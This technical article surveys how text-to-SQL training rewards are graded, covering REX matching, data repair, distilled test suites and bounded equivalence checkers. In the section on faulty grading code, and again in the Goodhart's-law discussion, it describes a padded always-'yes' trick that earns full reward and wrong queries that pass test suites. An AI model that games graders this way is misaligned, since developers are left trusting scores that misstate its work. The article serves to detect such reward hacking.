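DualSQL is a text-to-SQL system from Google and Ohio State University in which one model chooses the relevant tables and columns and then writes the query. Chen and colleagues trained it with a rule they call robust execution match (REX), which is stricter about rows than set matching and more lenient about columns.

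REX first checks whether the gold query contains `ORDER BY`. If it does, the rows must be in the same order. If not, the program looks for the pairing of rows that makes the two tables most similar. Next, it pairs columns by name where the names agree and by content where they don't. The result is a similarity score, which the program multiplies by

$$\frac{|G_{\mathrm{cols}}|}{\max(|G_{\mathrm{cols}}|,|S_{\mathrm{cols}}|)}\cdot\frac{|G_{\mathrm{rows}}|}{\max(|G_{\mathrm{rows}}|,|S_{\mathrm{rows}}|)},$$

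where $G$ is the gold result and $S$ the model's. If the model returns five rows instead of four, the score is at most 0.8. Only a score of exactly 1 counts as a match, so in practice any extra row or column means rejection.

Pairing $N$ rows takes on the order of $N^3$ steps, and trying every arrangement of $M$ columns multiplies that by $M!$. To save time on tables with more than four columns, REX lines up the rows using only the one or two columns with the most distinct values. If several rows share those values, REX could presumably line them up wrongly and reject a correct result.

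REX accepts rearranged columns but treats rows more strictly than ordinary execution accuracy, so it can raise or lower a model's score. On BIRD, the untrained Qwen3-4B model scored 59.6% under ordinary execution accuracy and 52.8% under REX. On Spider, its score rose from 78.9% to 81.4%, presumably because the column change accepted more additional answers than the row change rejected.

Chen and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model with each rule as the reward and scored both versions on BIRD:

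| Rule used as the reward | Execution accuracy | REX |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary execution accuracy | 69.2% | 63.7% |
| REX | 69.6% | 66.7% |

Training with REX improved the REX score by 3 points and execution accuracy by 0.4 points. The 3-point gain is partly expected, because the model was trained on the measure used to test it. But it also fits the error analysis, in which the model trained with the ordinary rule struggled with questions that require `DISTINCT` or `ORDER BY`, neither of which its reward could check. The stricter rule didn't lower execution accuracy, the benchmark's own measure, but the 0.4-point gain is too small to conclude much from. The REX-trained model's scores varied by about 0.3 points between evaluation runs, and the comparison appears to rest on one training run per rule.

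### A rule for each question

Checking the gold query for `ORDER BY` is a convenient way to decide whether row order matters, and Rai and colleagues do much the same. But annotators sometimes sort a result when the question doesn't ask for it, and the rule then rejects correct queries that leave the rows unsorted. It can also reject correct queries when rows tie. If the bookshop's list included order numbers, the two poetry rows would differ, and sorting by price alone could put either one first.

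Zhu and colleagues instead had their annotators choose the rule for each question while correcting BIRD's training data. The default is BIRD's set matching. For questions such as "List the product ID of the top five products, by descending order", they require every cell of the table to match, so order counts.

A third rule covers questions that ask for any few of many possible answers, such as the titles of any two papers by a certain author. A gold query with `LIMIT 2` would return two arbitrary papers, and a model that chose two others would get nothing. Zhu and colleagues removed the limit, so that the gold query returns the full set $G$ of the author's papers. The model's result $S$ earns the reward if

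$$S \subseteq G \quad\text{and}\quad |S| = 2.$$

The subset rule removes a false negative but makes accidental matches more likely, since a query with the wrong filter can pass by returning just two valid titles. Set matching is still the default, so a query that returns duplicate rows passes unless the annotators have chosen the list rule.

When it is unclear whether an answer should contain duplicates, the best remedy may be to reword the question. Zhu and colleagues' checklist includes a check for this ambiguity. With "list each title once" in the question, a multiset rule no longer rejects queries based on a reasonable reading.

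### Dropping or repairing weak questions

No comparison rule helps if wrong queries very often return the gold answer. Rai and colleagues dropped every question whose gold answer was empty, consisted only of NULLs or was a single 0. Running the gold query once is enough to detect all three cases.

Yao and colleagues removed questions with empty results before training Arctic-Text2SQL-R1. They found that many gold queries in BIRD and Spider return nothing and that such questions can produce "spurious or uninformative rewards". They also removed questions whose queries take more than five seconds. The two filters cut BIRD's training set from 9,428 questions to 8,017 (15%) and Spider's from 8,659 to 6,972 (19%). They don't mention removing questions whose answer is NULL or 0.

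In SQL-R1, Ma and colleagues state that the gold queries for their 200,000 supervised fine-tuning examples all return non-null results. They mention no such filter for their 5,000 reinforcement learning questions, which they sampled at random from the complex part of a synthetic dataset. The filter would have mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on the query's result.

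If a developer drops every question whose gold query returns nothing, the model might learn to avoid empty results even when they are correct. The developer can repair these questions instead. Zhu and colleagues changed the filter conditions until the gold query returned something. Yao and colleagues worked with a synthetic dataset that had schemas but no rows, so they had GPT-4o write rows for each table and repeated this until the gold query returned a result.

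The next check is for gold queries whose answer depends on chance, as when `ORDER BY price LIMIT 1` returns one of the bookshop's two poetry rows. Rai and colleagues tested for this by running each gold query on a copy of the database with the rows stored in a different order. If the result changes, the query depends on a tie or on a `LIMIT` without a sort. If storage order decides which of two tied rows comes first, one random shuffle misses the tie half the time, and $k$ independent shuffles all miss it with probability $2^{-k}$, or about 3% for five shuffles.

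Shuffling finds only the ties that exist in the data, so anyone who later adds databases to the reward should repeat the check on each one. Zhu and colleagues rewrote gold queries that ignored ties so that they return all the tied rows.

The last check concerns the filters. Zhu and colleagues' reviewers ask of every question whether each of its conditions actually constrains the result. A program can do much of this work by removing one condition at a time from the gold query and running it again. Here is the check applied to the retailer's question about how many customers in a city made a completed purchase in 2025:

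| Removed from the gold query | Leeds | York |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 |
| City | 4 | 4 |
| Year | **3** | 2 |
| Status | **3** | 2 |
| `DISTINCT` | **3** | 2 |

For Leeds, three of the four removals leave the answer unchanged, so a model that omitted any one of those parts would still be rewarded. Every removal changes the answer for York, so asking about York instead fixes the question without adding a row to the database. The check takes one extra run per condition, and somebody has to review the questions it flags, because a condition can be redundant on every database. For example, if a query requires an age over 30, also requiring an age over 20 never changes the answer.

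Zhu and colleagues ran two automatic tests on each corrected question. The new gold query had to return a non-empty result, and that result had to differ from the old gold query's. Questions that failed either test went back to the annotators. The second test flags corrections that had no effect, but it also flags sound ones whose effect doesn't show on the example database, such as changing `>=` to `>` when no value lies on the boundary.

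Chen and colleagues screened by difficulty instead. They removed 2,715 BIRD questions that a small model answered correctly in all 16 attempts and 466 that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 32. They then reviewed the failures by hand, corrected 384 annotation errors and put the corrected questions back. Questions that a strong model always fails are evidently worth checking for faulty gold queries. Questions that every attempt passes are harder to interpret, since they might be easy or might have answers that wrong queries also match.

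### When the grading code is wrong

A reward can also fail because of an ordinary programming mistake. *AgentTune* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python library of the same name for training models that use tools. The library comes with 26 ready-made reward functions, some of them for SQL. Rai and colleagues tested its SQL reward on 360 yes/no questions, 314 of which had the answer "yes". They compared the gold queries with a trick response that padded a query with an always-true condition and then answered "yes" regardless of the question.

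The gold queries scored 3.10 on every question. The trick also scored 3.10 on all 314 questions with the answer "yes", but −2.0 on the other 46, for an average of 2.45. The lower average would not have kept a model trained with GRPO from learning the trick, because GRPO compares only attempts at the same question. On 314 of the 360 questions, the trick and a correct query would have received the same advantage.

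Rai and colleagues also found a second mistake: the reward treated every database result as empty, so adding rows or databases could not help. The library's maintainers accepted a correction for both faults, which lowered the trick's average to 2.20. Adding an optional term that compares the query's result with the gold result lowered it to 1.20, against 5.10 for the gold queries. Most of the protection therefore comes from this term, which the user has to switch on.

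AgentTune stops training with an error if a reward function crashes, instead of continuing with a score of 0. Neither of these faults caused a crash, so this safeguard didn't catch them. Testing the reward on a few deliberately bad answers before training would have caught both. A constant, an empty result, a padded query and a fixed "yes" should all score clearly below a correct query on the same question.

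## Building a distilled test suite of databases

To catch the remaining wrong queries, a developer needs databases with different rows. Zhong and colleagues generate many random databases and keep a small set, the distilled test suite, that separates the gold query from nearly all of its neighbour queries, which are copies of the gold query with one small change. A database separates two queries if they return different results on it. The method needs only the gold queries and the schema, so a developer can build the suite before any model has answered a question.

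### Neighbour queries

In the example that Zhong and colleagues use, the gold query finds the names of people aged 34 or over whose name contains "Alice":

```sql
SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34 AND name LIKE '%Alice%'
```

A program makes the neighbours by changing one part at a time:

| Part | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A random number, or the original plus or minus 1 (0.001 for decimals) | `age >= 33` |
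| Text | A random string, a piece of the original, or the original joined to a random string | `LIKE '%Bob%'` |
| Comparison operator | Another operator | `age > 34` |
| Column name | Another column | `SELECT age` |
| Any stretch of the query | Removed | No condition on age |

The program discards neighbour queries that don't run. It doesn't change words that have no effect, such as `ASC`, because SQL sorts in ascending order by default.

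Two changes to the gold query at once could cancel out. Replacing `>=` with `>` and 34 with 33 turns `age >= 34` into `age > 33`, which is the same condition when ages are whole numbers. A single change nearly always produces a query that is wrong but close to the gold one.

Models make many mistakes that are not on this list, but the rows needed to separate all the neighbours from the gold query should expose many other wrong queries too. These rows must include people just below, exactly at and above the age limit, some called Alice and some not.

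### Random databases

The program first orders the tables by their foreign keys, which are columns whose values must occur in another table. In the example, each person's birth state must occur in the table of states, so the program fills that table before the table of people. It then picks each person's birth state at random from the states it has generated.

Other columns get random values of the right type, such as numbers from the whole range between $-2^{63}$ and $2^{63}$ or random strings for text. If the tables held only these values, the gold query would return an empty table practically every time and the method would fail, because the chance that a random age is exactly 34 is about 1 in $2^{64}$ and a random string almost never contains "Alice". The program therefore also inserts constants from the gold query and close variants of them, such as 34, 35, "Alice" and "aAlicegg".

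### Selecting the databases

Let $N_g$ be the set of neighbours of the gold query $g$, and let $D_S(g,q)$ be 1 if at least one database in the suite $S$ separates $g$ from $q$, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find the smallest suite that separates every neighbour:

$$\min_{S_g}\ |S_g| \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{S_g}(g,q)=1 \ \text{ for all } q\in N_g.$$

Finding the smallest suite would take too long, so the program goes through the random databases one by one and keeps each one that separates a neighbour no earlier database has separated:

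```text
suite = empty
left  = neighbours of g
repeat 1,000 times:
    w = random database for the schema, seeded from g
    caught = queries in left whose result on w differs from g's
    if caught is not empty:
        add w to suite
        remove caught from left
return suite
```

Here are three rounds for the Alice query, with six neighbours: the five examples in the table above and one that drops the condition on the name. The people in round 1 come from an example by Zhong and colleagues, and the other two databases are made up in the same style.

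| Round | People (name, age) | Gold result | Neighbours separated for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice, 34; aAlicegg, 35; qwertyasdf, 24601; gg-no-re, 33 | Alice, aAlicegg | `SELECT age`; `age > 34`; `LIKE '%Bob%'`; no condition on the name |
| 2 | Alice, 34; Alicetq, −5120 | Alice | No condition on age |
| 3 | Alice, 35; aAlicegg, 33 | Alice | `age >= 33` |

The first database doesn't separate two of the neighbours from the gold query because its only person under 34 isn't called Alice, so the gold query excludes that person by name, whatever the condition on age. In round 2, a person named Alicetq separates the neighbour that lacks the age condition, but is far too young to separate the one with `age >= 33`. That requires an Alice who is exactly 33, and one appears in round 3. All six neighbours are now separated, so the program keeps no more databases for this query.

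The database from round 3 would also have exposed the missing age condition, which makes the one from round 2 redundant, but the program never removes a database it has kept. A person could separate all six neighbours by hand with a single table containing Alice (34), aAlicegg (33) and qwertyasdf (35).

### Size and cost

Zhong and colleagues built a suite for the 1,034 questions of Spider's development set, which use 20 schemas. The gold queries had 94 neighbours on average. Trying 1,000 random databases per schema took about a week on 16 CPUs.

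| | Spider's original databases | Test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 20 | 695 |
| Disk space | 0.10 GB | 3.27 GB |
| Time to run every gold query, on one CPU | 1.2 minutes | 75.3 minutes |
| Neighbours not separated | 5% | 0.44% |

All questions about the same schema share databases, so a query runs on 42 databases on average, including many that the program kept for other questions. This takes about 4.4 seconds per query.

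That is easily manageable for a benchmark, but training needs far more runs. Yao and colleagues kept 6,972 Spider questions for Arctic-Text2SQL-R1. With 16 rollouts per question, one pass through the data would take about 135 CPU-hours at the same speed, which is still manageable because the runs can go in parallel. Building the suite could take more compute. The published Spider suite covers the development set, not the training set, and at a week per 20 schemas, covering all 200 of Spider's databases would take 16 CPUs ten weeks.

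Much smaller suites are possible. In *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers*, Osokin, Saparina and Yarullin (2022) adapted the method so they could test hundreds of candidate queries per question. They built a separate suite for each gold query and limited every table to 100 rows. Their Spider suites average 1.8 databases per query, and a test takes 0.2 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for the original suite on their machines.

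### How reliable the suite is

Most of the neighbours that Zhong and colleagues' suite fails to separate from the gold query are equivalent to it. For example, one gold query uses the condition `COUNT(*) > 1` to keep the conductors who appear in more than one row, and one of its neighbours uses `COUNT(*) != 1`. Every group has at least one row, so the two conditions always give the same result.

The 0.44% is still an optimistic figure, because the program chose the databases to separate precisely these neighbours. Osokin and colleagues generated a new set of neighbours for five datasets and measured what share of them each suite separated:

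| Dataset | Original database | Suite of Zhong and colleagues | Suite of Osokin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 89.1% | 96.1% | 98.8% |
| GeoQuery | 93.2% | 52.6% | 98.9% |
| IMDB | 14.9% | 79.4% | 99.6% |
| Yelp | 15.8% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| Academic | 5.5% | 92.1% | 95.2% |

On GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, the original suite did worse than the single database it was meant to improve on. For a third of the gold queries, every database in the suite gave an empty result, so even a query that always returns nothing could pass. Osokin and colleagues found that gold queries with many conditions often returned nothing, or a zero or NULL if they computed an aggregate. They also had to improve the code that reads constants from the gold query so that it could handle table aliases, as in `FROM cars AS T WHERE T.mpg > 20`. The program needs the constant 20 to place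 values near the boundary.

To fix this, they first look for a database on which the gold query returns something, and only then check the neighbours. A few queries were still difficult. For example, a query for years with at least 50 concerts returns nothing unless 50 rows have the same year, which hardly ever happens in a random table of at most 100 rows. Many wrong queries also passed when a count came out as 1, and Osokin and colleagues think their program should probably have treated such results as empty.

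Zhong and colleagues also tested their suite on queries written by models. From the submissions of the 21 leaderboard systems, they read a random sample of 100 queries that the suite accepted but exact set match, Spider's official measure, rejected. All were equivalent to their gold queries. The first author received the submissions only after finishing the suite, so he could not have tailored it to them.

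Finding no errors in 100 queries is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The sample also leaves out wrong queries that both measures accept. On WikiSQL, a dataset with much simpler queries, a comparison of the two measures on about 200,000 queries from eight models found one wrong query that had passed the suite.

A reward should run the query as the model wrote it, which the Spider comparison did not do. Exact set match ignores constants, so to make the comparison fair, Zhong and colleagues tried every way of putting the gold query's constants into the model's query and accepted it if any version passed. A reward computed this way would not train a model to get names, dates or amounts right.

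The reward function should also run the query on the original database. One system that Osokin and colleagues tested passed their suites for 84.1% of questions but matched the gold result on the original database for only 79.7%, so the suites evidently did not include that database.

### What the suite misses

#### Rare combinations of rows

Suppose a gold query has $W$ conditions and a random row meets each of them with probability $p$, independently of the others. To expose a neighbour that drops one condition, a row has to fail that condition and meet all the rest, which has probability

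$$p^{\,W-1}(1-p).$$

With $p = 1/2$, one row in 4 will do this for a query with two conditions, but only about one in 17 million will for a query with 24. Spider's development queries have at most two conditions, whereas one query in ATIS, a dataset about flights, has 24. Zhong and colleagues estimate that their suites can reliably evaluate all of the Spider questions but only 76% of those in ATIS.

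Exact boundaries cause a similar problem. Distinguishing `COUNT(*) > 5000` from `COUNT(*) > 4999` requires a group of exactly 5,000 rows. Random data can also fail to distinguish conditions on decimals, such as `< 2.31` and `<= 2.31`, which differ only at exactly 2.31.

#### Databases that could not exist

A basketball database might have a column that records whether team A won, and columns for both teams' scores. A model could find A's wins by using the first column or comparing the scores. On real data, the two queries return the same games. But the schema doesn't state the rule that connects the columns, so a random database can contain a game that A lost despite having the higher score, and the suite then rejects a query that users would accept.

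Zhong and colleagues rarely saw this in practice, because models usually chose the column that the question mentioned. They recommend that anyone who builds a new dataset also specify how to generate databases for it.

*ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer add rules that the schema leaves out. In an example from a BIRD database of Californian schools, the gold query counts the schools in a county with `COUNT(School)`, and the model's query uses `COUNT(CDSCode)`, which counts their ID codes. The results differ only if a school's name is missing. A developer who knows that names are never missing can declare this, and ParSEval will not generate a database on which the queries' results differ.

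ParSEval builds its data from the gold query rather than at random. It determines which cases the data should cover, such as a row that passes a filter, a row that fails it and a row with no match in a join. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions, then fills in the tables. ParSEval saves time by reusing earlier databases. If it has already generated schools in Amador County, a new query about Orange County needs only rows for Orange, because the Amador schools cover the case of a row that fails the filter.

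#### Conditions that only the model wrote

The suite tests every part of the gold query, but a model can add parts of its own. The one error that Zhong and colleagues found on WikiSQL came about in this way:

```sql
-- gold query
SELECT MAX(col2) FROM t WHERE col4 = 10

-- model's query
SELECT MAX(col2) FROM t WHERE col2 > 10 AND col4 = 10
```

The extra condition affects the result only if the correct maximum is 10 or less, which never happened in databases with random numbers of up to 19 digits. Nothing in the gold query indicates that small values of `col2` are important, so the program did not specifically insert any.

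An unnecessary condition on text is easier to catch. If a model adds `status = 'completed'`, the random strings in that column will almost never match, so the query will usually return nothing. To catch every extra condition, a developer would have to generate separate databases for each model query, as equivalence checkers do.

#### Faulty gold queries

Errors in the gold queries do more harm with a test suite, because a correct query that happens to match a faulty gold query on the original database will probably fail on another. A developer should therefore correct the gold queries first. Rai and colleagues add that some queries fail a suite only because of ties or an ambiguous gold query, so not every failure is a mistake by the model.

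*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) generates test databases without using the gold query. A language model picks the tables and columns that seem relevant to the question and writes rows for them. In a separate call, a language model scores the data from 1 to 10 on criteria such as variety and valid links between tables. If the average is below 8, its feedback is used to revise the data, up to three times.

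The gold query then returned a non-empty result for 82% of the questions in BIRD and 93% in Spider. Although the gold query no longer influences the data, Habibollah and Rafiei still run it on the new database to get the reference answer, so a faulty gold query can still make the grading wrong.

### Suites for BIRD and for training

Zhong and colleagues published suites for eleven datasets in 2020. BIRD, released later, has no standard suite. *CodeS* (2024), which describes a family of text-to-SQL models, uses test-suite accuracy for Spider but only execution accuracy for BIRD, on the grounds that BIRD's databases contain so many values that false positives should be rare. BIRD's databases average about 549,000 rows, compared with 2,000 for Spider's.

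But even a large database can fail to tell queries apart when a question uses only a small slice of the data, as the results of Osokin and colleagues also suggest. The original databases of IMDB, Yelp and Academic are 1.5 to 4.3 GB each, yet they distinguished fewer than a sixth of the neighbours from their gold queries. Many of the gold queries returned nothing, and slow queries may also have contributed. A developer who wants a suite for BIRD can generate one with ParSEval or SynSQL, or by running the original method on BIRD's schemas.

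None of the recent systems described so far uses a distilled test suite as its training reward. *Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is typical in using one only for evaluation. It trains models on 20,000 questions from BIRD, Spider and a synthetic dataset, then reports test-suite accuracy on Spider. In training, the model gets up to four attempts at a question, with hints about which clauses differ from the gold query. The rollout ends as soon as a query's result matches the gold result.

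Their reward also includes a term for similarity to the gold query's structure and wording, but it gives no protection against lucky matches on the first attempt, because it measures the improvement from the first attempt to the last. If the first attempt matches, there is no second one, so the improvement is zero. With the published weights, a correct query and a lucky one then both get 2.75 points.

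Despite this, the seven-billion-parameter model gained almost as much in test-suite accuracy (7.1 points) as in execution accuracy (7.4 points), so most of its improvement came from writing more correct queries.

Researchers have used other stricter checks in training. Zhu and colleagues use an equivalence checker, and Rai and colleagues run each query on two or three hidden copies of the database.

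An experiment by Osokin and colleagues gives some idea of what a test suite could change. Without training anything, they had three existing systems generate up to several hundred or a thousand candidate queries per question and took the first one that passed a check. The check was a match on the original database in one version and on their test suite in the other. The table shows the results on their Spider development questions.

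| System | No search: EX | No search: TS | Search on one database: EX | Search on one database: TS | Search on the suite: TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 77.0% | 72.2% | 94.4% | 86.9% | 90.1% |
| BRIDGE | 66.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 81.9% | 84.0% |
| SQ-QDMR | 80.4% | 72.5% | 98.0% | 84.0% | 94.4% |

Searching on one database found many more correct queries, but also many more wrong queries that happened to return the right result. The gap between execution accuracy (EX) and test-suite accuracy (TS) grew from 4.8 to 7.5 points for T5-3B, from 3.6 to 9.1 for BRIDGE and from 7.9 to 14.0 for SQ-QDMR. Reinforcement learning with an execution-accuracy reward similarly favors any query that returns the right result, even if the query is wrong.

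Searching on the suite raised test-suite accuracy by a further 2 to 10 points. This comparison can't reveal wrong queries that the suite accepts, because the same suite both guided the search and measured accuracy.

Anyone can write an incorrect query that passes the suite because it differs from the gold query only in extreme cases. Zhong and colleagues had never seen a model do this, but they warned that this could change once researchers began to optimise for test-suite accuracy. They cited Goodhart's law, according to which a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. Their evidence for the suite's reliability comes from systems not trained to pass it. Anyone who uses a suite as a reward should therefore repeat the manual check on queries from the trained model, or grade them with databases not used in training.

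For training, Zhong and colleagues suggest saving computation by comparing the two queries on a single random database seeded with the gold query's constants. On the 21 leaderboard submissions, this produced exactly the same verdicts as the full suite with a small fraction of the computation. They still recommend the full suite for evaluation, because one database cannot distinguish the gold query from all its neighbours, but they consider occasional errors tolerable in training.

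They did not train a model this way. Given what Osokin and colleagues found about empty results, a developer who tries it should at least make sure the gold query returns rows on the chosen database.

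## Searching for a database on which two queries differ

A developer builds a test suite before the model writes its query, so the suite can miss errors that the developer couldn't predict from the gold query. One such error was the needless condition `col2 > 10` in the WikiSQL example from the previous section. Someone who could see both queries could expose it with a single row that has 5 in `col2` and 10 in `col4`. The gold query then returns 5 and the model's query returns NULL. Equivalence checkers automate this step by searching for a counterexample, a database on which the two queries return different results.

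### Tables with unknown values

No program can decide equivalence for all databases, so some checkers limit the size of the tables. He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VeriEQL*, describe a checker that decides whether two queries are equivalent up to a bound $K$:

$$q_1 \simeq_K q_2 \iff [\![q_1]\!]_D = [\![q_2]\!]_D \ \text{ for all } D \in \mathcal{D} \text{ whose tables have at most } K \text{ rows each.}$$

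Even with one row per table, there are far too many databases to try one by one, because a column can hold any integer. VeriEQL therefore puts variables in place of the values, so that one symbolic database stands for all of them. It then passes a formula to Z3, a constraint solver that either finds values satisfying the formula or proves that there are none:

$$\Phi = \Phi_C \wedge \Phi_{q_1} \wedge \Phi_{q_2} \wedge \neg\Phi_{=}.$$

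The first part, $\Phi_C$, contains the schema's constraints, such as keys. The next two describe what each query returns, and the last requires the two results to differ.

SpotIt, the tool that found several of the BIRD errors described earlier, builds on VeriEQL. To explain the method, Klopfenstein and colleagues use a table `R` with a single row and two queries:

```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1
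SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2
```

Call the unknown ID $x_1$. Each query returns at most one row: $t_2$, with the value $x_3$, for the first query, and $t_3$, with the value $x_4$, for the second. A flag, $\mathrm{Del}$, marks a row that the query has filtered out. The first query then becomes

$$\big(x_1 > 1 \rightarrow x_3 = x_1 \wedge \neg\mathrm{Del}(t_2)\big) \wedge \big(x_1 \le 1 \rightarrow \mathrm{Del}(t_2)\big).$$

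In words, if the ID is above 1, the result contains it, and otherwise the result is empty. The formula for the second query is the same with 2 in place of 1, $x_4$ in place of $x_3$ and $t_3$ in place of $t_2$. The last condition is that the results differ, which leaves only one possibility:

| Value of $x_1$ | First query | Second query | Results differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Empty | Empty | No |
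| 2 | 2 | Empty | **Yes** |
| 3 or more | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | No |

The solver returns $x_1 = 2$, and the counterexample database is a table with the single ID 2.

If the second condition were `id >= 2`, no integer would satisfy the formula, and the solver would prove that no one-row table separates the queries. If IDs could be decimals, 1.5 would separate them.

VeriEQL handles joins similarly, by forming every pair of rows from the two tables and marking those that don't meet the join condition as deleted. He and colleagues illustrate this with a task from the programming site LeetCode, which asks for a query to recommend pages that a user's friends like but the user doesn't. One version of the query uses an inner join and the other a left join. The solver finds a database in which the user has no friends, so the inner join returns nothing and the left join returns rows with NULL instead of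 a page. The number of row combinations grows quickly, and a join of three tables with five rows each already has 125.

The schema's constraints determine which databases are allowed. In the bookshop, `COUNT(order_id)` and `COUNT(DISTINCT order_id)` return the same number for the orders table because no two orders can share an ID. A checker that ignored this constraint would propose a table that lists order 1 twice. VeriEQL can encode primary and foreign keys, columns that must not be NULL, and limits on values, such as allowing only positive numbers. More than 95% of the query pairs that He and colleagues tested involve such constraints.

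VeriEQL refuted equivalence or proved it up to the bound for 77% of 24,455 query pairs, which came mostly from LeetCode. The best earlier bounded checker did so for less than 2%.

### What SpotIt adds

VeriEQL treats text and dates as integers, so it can check which of two dates is earlier but can't extract the year from a date, which some BIRD gold queries require. SpotIt represents a date as three numbers and adds conditions that exclude impossible dates, including 29 February outside leap years. It also supports common text operations, such as `LIKE` and substring extraction, and SQLite's automatic conversions between text, numbers and dates.

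VeriEQL compares results as multisets, or as ordered lists if the query sorts them. Klopfenstein and colleagues added set matching to follow BIRD's rule. Set matching ignores duplicate rows, so the solver can never find a counterexample for a list query whose only error is a missing `DISTINCT`.

In one of SpotIt's published counterexamples, for a question about trading cards, the results nevertheless differ only in that the gold query returns a card's legal status once and the model's query returns it twice. SpotIt therefore may not have applied the set rule consistently. A checker used in a reward should compare results by the same rule as the rest of the reward.

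SpotIt starts with one row per table and increases the limit step by step:

```text
for k = 1 to K:
    ask the solver for a database with at most k rows per table
    if the solver proves that there is none:
        continue with the next k
    if the solver returns a database D:
        run both queries on D in SQLite
        if the results differ, return D
    if the solver times out or a query is unsupported:
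        stop
return nothing
```

Starting with small databases keeps the counterexamples short enough for a person to read. Running the queries in SQLite catches cases where the formula doesn't match how the database engine behaves.

In one such case, two queries selected the author of the most viewed post, and the proposed database had two posts, both with a NULL view count. VeriEQL broke the tie differently for the two queries and predicted different authors. SQLite returned the same author for both, so the counterexample was false.

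Klopfenstein and colleagues also reuse counterexamples. They tested ten text-to-SQL systems, and when they found a counterexample for one system's query, they ran the other systems' queries for the same question on it. This requires no solver, so it can refute queries that the checker doesn't support. Reusing counterexamples lowered the systems' measured accuracy by up to one further percentage point. In training, rollouts for the same question could also share counterexamples.

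### Coverage, time and table size

Klopfenstein and colleagues used the 1,533 questions in BIRD's development set and checked only queries that had already passed BIRD's own test. They set the bound to five rows and allowed 600 seconds per check. They also tried OmniSQL and GPT-5 on the 135 SQLite questions of Spider 2.0.

| | BIRD, ten systems | Spider 2.0, two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Query pairs that SpotIt can encode | 93.6% to 97.1% | 60.9% and 50.9% |
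| Average time when it finds a counterexample | 0.9 to 3.9 seconds | 3.4 and 1.1 seconds |
| Counterexamples that SQLite confirms | 93.3% to 96.2% | Not reported |

The original VeriEQL could encode only 84.5% to 87.4% of the same BIRD pairs. On Spider 2.0, just over half of the unsupported queries use window functions, which compute values such as a rank or a running total across rows. SpotIt doesn't support recursive queries either.

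The average times exclude pairs without a counterexample, and therefore all correct queries. For these pairs, the solver has to rule out every database up to the bound, which can take far longer.

Chen and colleagues, who developed ParSEval, ran the original VeriEQL on 1,534 BIRD pairs with a limit of 360 seconds. A quarter of the checks finished within 2.7 seconds, but the median was 169 seconds, and VeriEQL could not handle at least a quarter of the pairs. A reward function that used VeriEQL would be slow mainly on correct rollouts, unless the developer set a much shorter time limit. Zhu and colleagues have nonetheless used an equivalence checker as part of a training reward.

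Small tables are enough to expose most errors. When Klopfenstein and colleagues varied the row limit from one to seven for one system, SpotIt found many more counterexamples with two rows than with one, but raising the limit beyond three added few. A single row can't distinguish a sum from an average or the earliest visit from the latest, but two rows usually can.

Some errors show up only on tables with more rows than the bound allows. Suppose a question asks for the five most expensive items in a table, and the model omits `LIMIT 5`. The correct query and the wrong one return the same items on any table with at most five rows, so with $K = 5$ the checker finds no counterexample, although a sixth item would expose the error. The checker also misses the difference between a query for customers with more than five orders and one for customers with more than six.

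### What each verdict proves

If SQLite confirms a counterexample, the two queries are not equivalent under the chosen comparison rule, but the counterexample doesn't show which query is wrong. When Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected a sample of counterexamples by hand, the gold query was wrong more often than the model's.

A counterexample may also be a database that could never occur. One BIRD question asks for the average build-up speed of the Heart of Midlothian football team. The model's query uses `AVG`, which skips missing speeds, while the gold query divides the sum of the speeds by the number of rows, including any without a speed. SpotIt found a table on which the two queries differ, with one speed NULL and the other −2. No speed is missing in BIRD's data.

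Tremante, He and colleagues (2026), in *SpotIt+*, present a later version of the tool that tries to exclude such databases by deriving further constraints from the benchmark's data. The program looks for five kinds of pattern:

| Pattern in the data | Example |
|---|---|
| A numeric column stays within a range | Ages from 30 to 60 |
| A column has at most 30 different values | T-shirt sizes |
| A column has no NULLs | Build-up speeds |
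| One column determines another | A country code determines the country's name |
| One numeric column is never larger than another | A minimum and a maximum price |

Some of these patterns are accidents of the data, so a language model decides which to keep. It can also widen a range, for example by allowing ages from 0 to 120.

This step can recover a real counterexample that the constraints would rule out. One question asks about districts where the average income is above 8,000 but no more than 9,000, and the gold query wrongly includes 8,000. The lowest income in the data is 8,110, so constraining incomes to the data's range kept the checker from using a district at exactly 8,000, the only value on which the queries differ. After the language model relaxed the range, the checker found the counterexample.

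Of the queries that SpotIt had refuted, between a quarter and a third passed with the additional constraints. The smaller search space also reduced the average time to find a counterexample from 1.7 to 0.9 seconds. Leaving out the language model's review changed the measured accuracies by less than a percentage point, so the constraints mattered more than the review.

The language model's decisions about which rules to keep can still determine whether a query is accepted. In two BIRD questions, about the most common type of chemical bond and the most common nationality of racing drivers, the generated query counts a column that could contain NULLs, while the gold query counts IDs. Neither column has any NULLs in the data. SpotIt+ kept the absence of NULLs as a rule for bond types and accepted that query, but dropped it for nationalities and refuted the other.

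Chen and colleagues take the opposite view of the bond example. They say ParSEval failed because it did not find a database on which `COUNT(bond_id)` and `COUNT(bond_type)` differ. Only the database's owner can say whether `bond_type` may contain NULLs.

If the checker completes its search without finding a counterexample, the queries are equivalent on all databases with at most $K$ rows per table, provided the formula describes the queries correctly. The queries may still differ on larger tables. Other tools, such as SQLSolver, try to prove equivalence for databases of any size, but they support fewer kinds of query.

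Even small differences in wording can prevent these proofs. For example, to find the players with the highest rating, one query can select players for whom no other player has a higher rating, and another can select players whose rating equals the maximum. The two queries are equivalent as long as no rating is missing, but the formal tools that Chen and colleagues tried could not prove this within 360 seconds.

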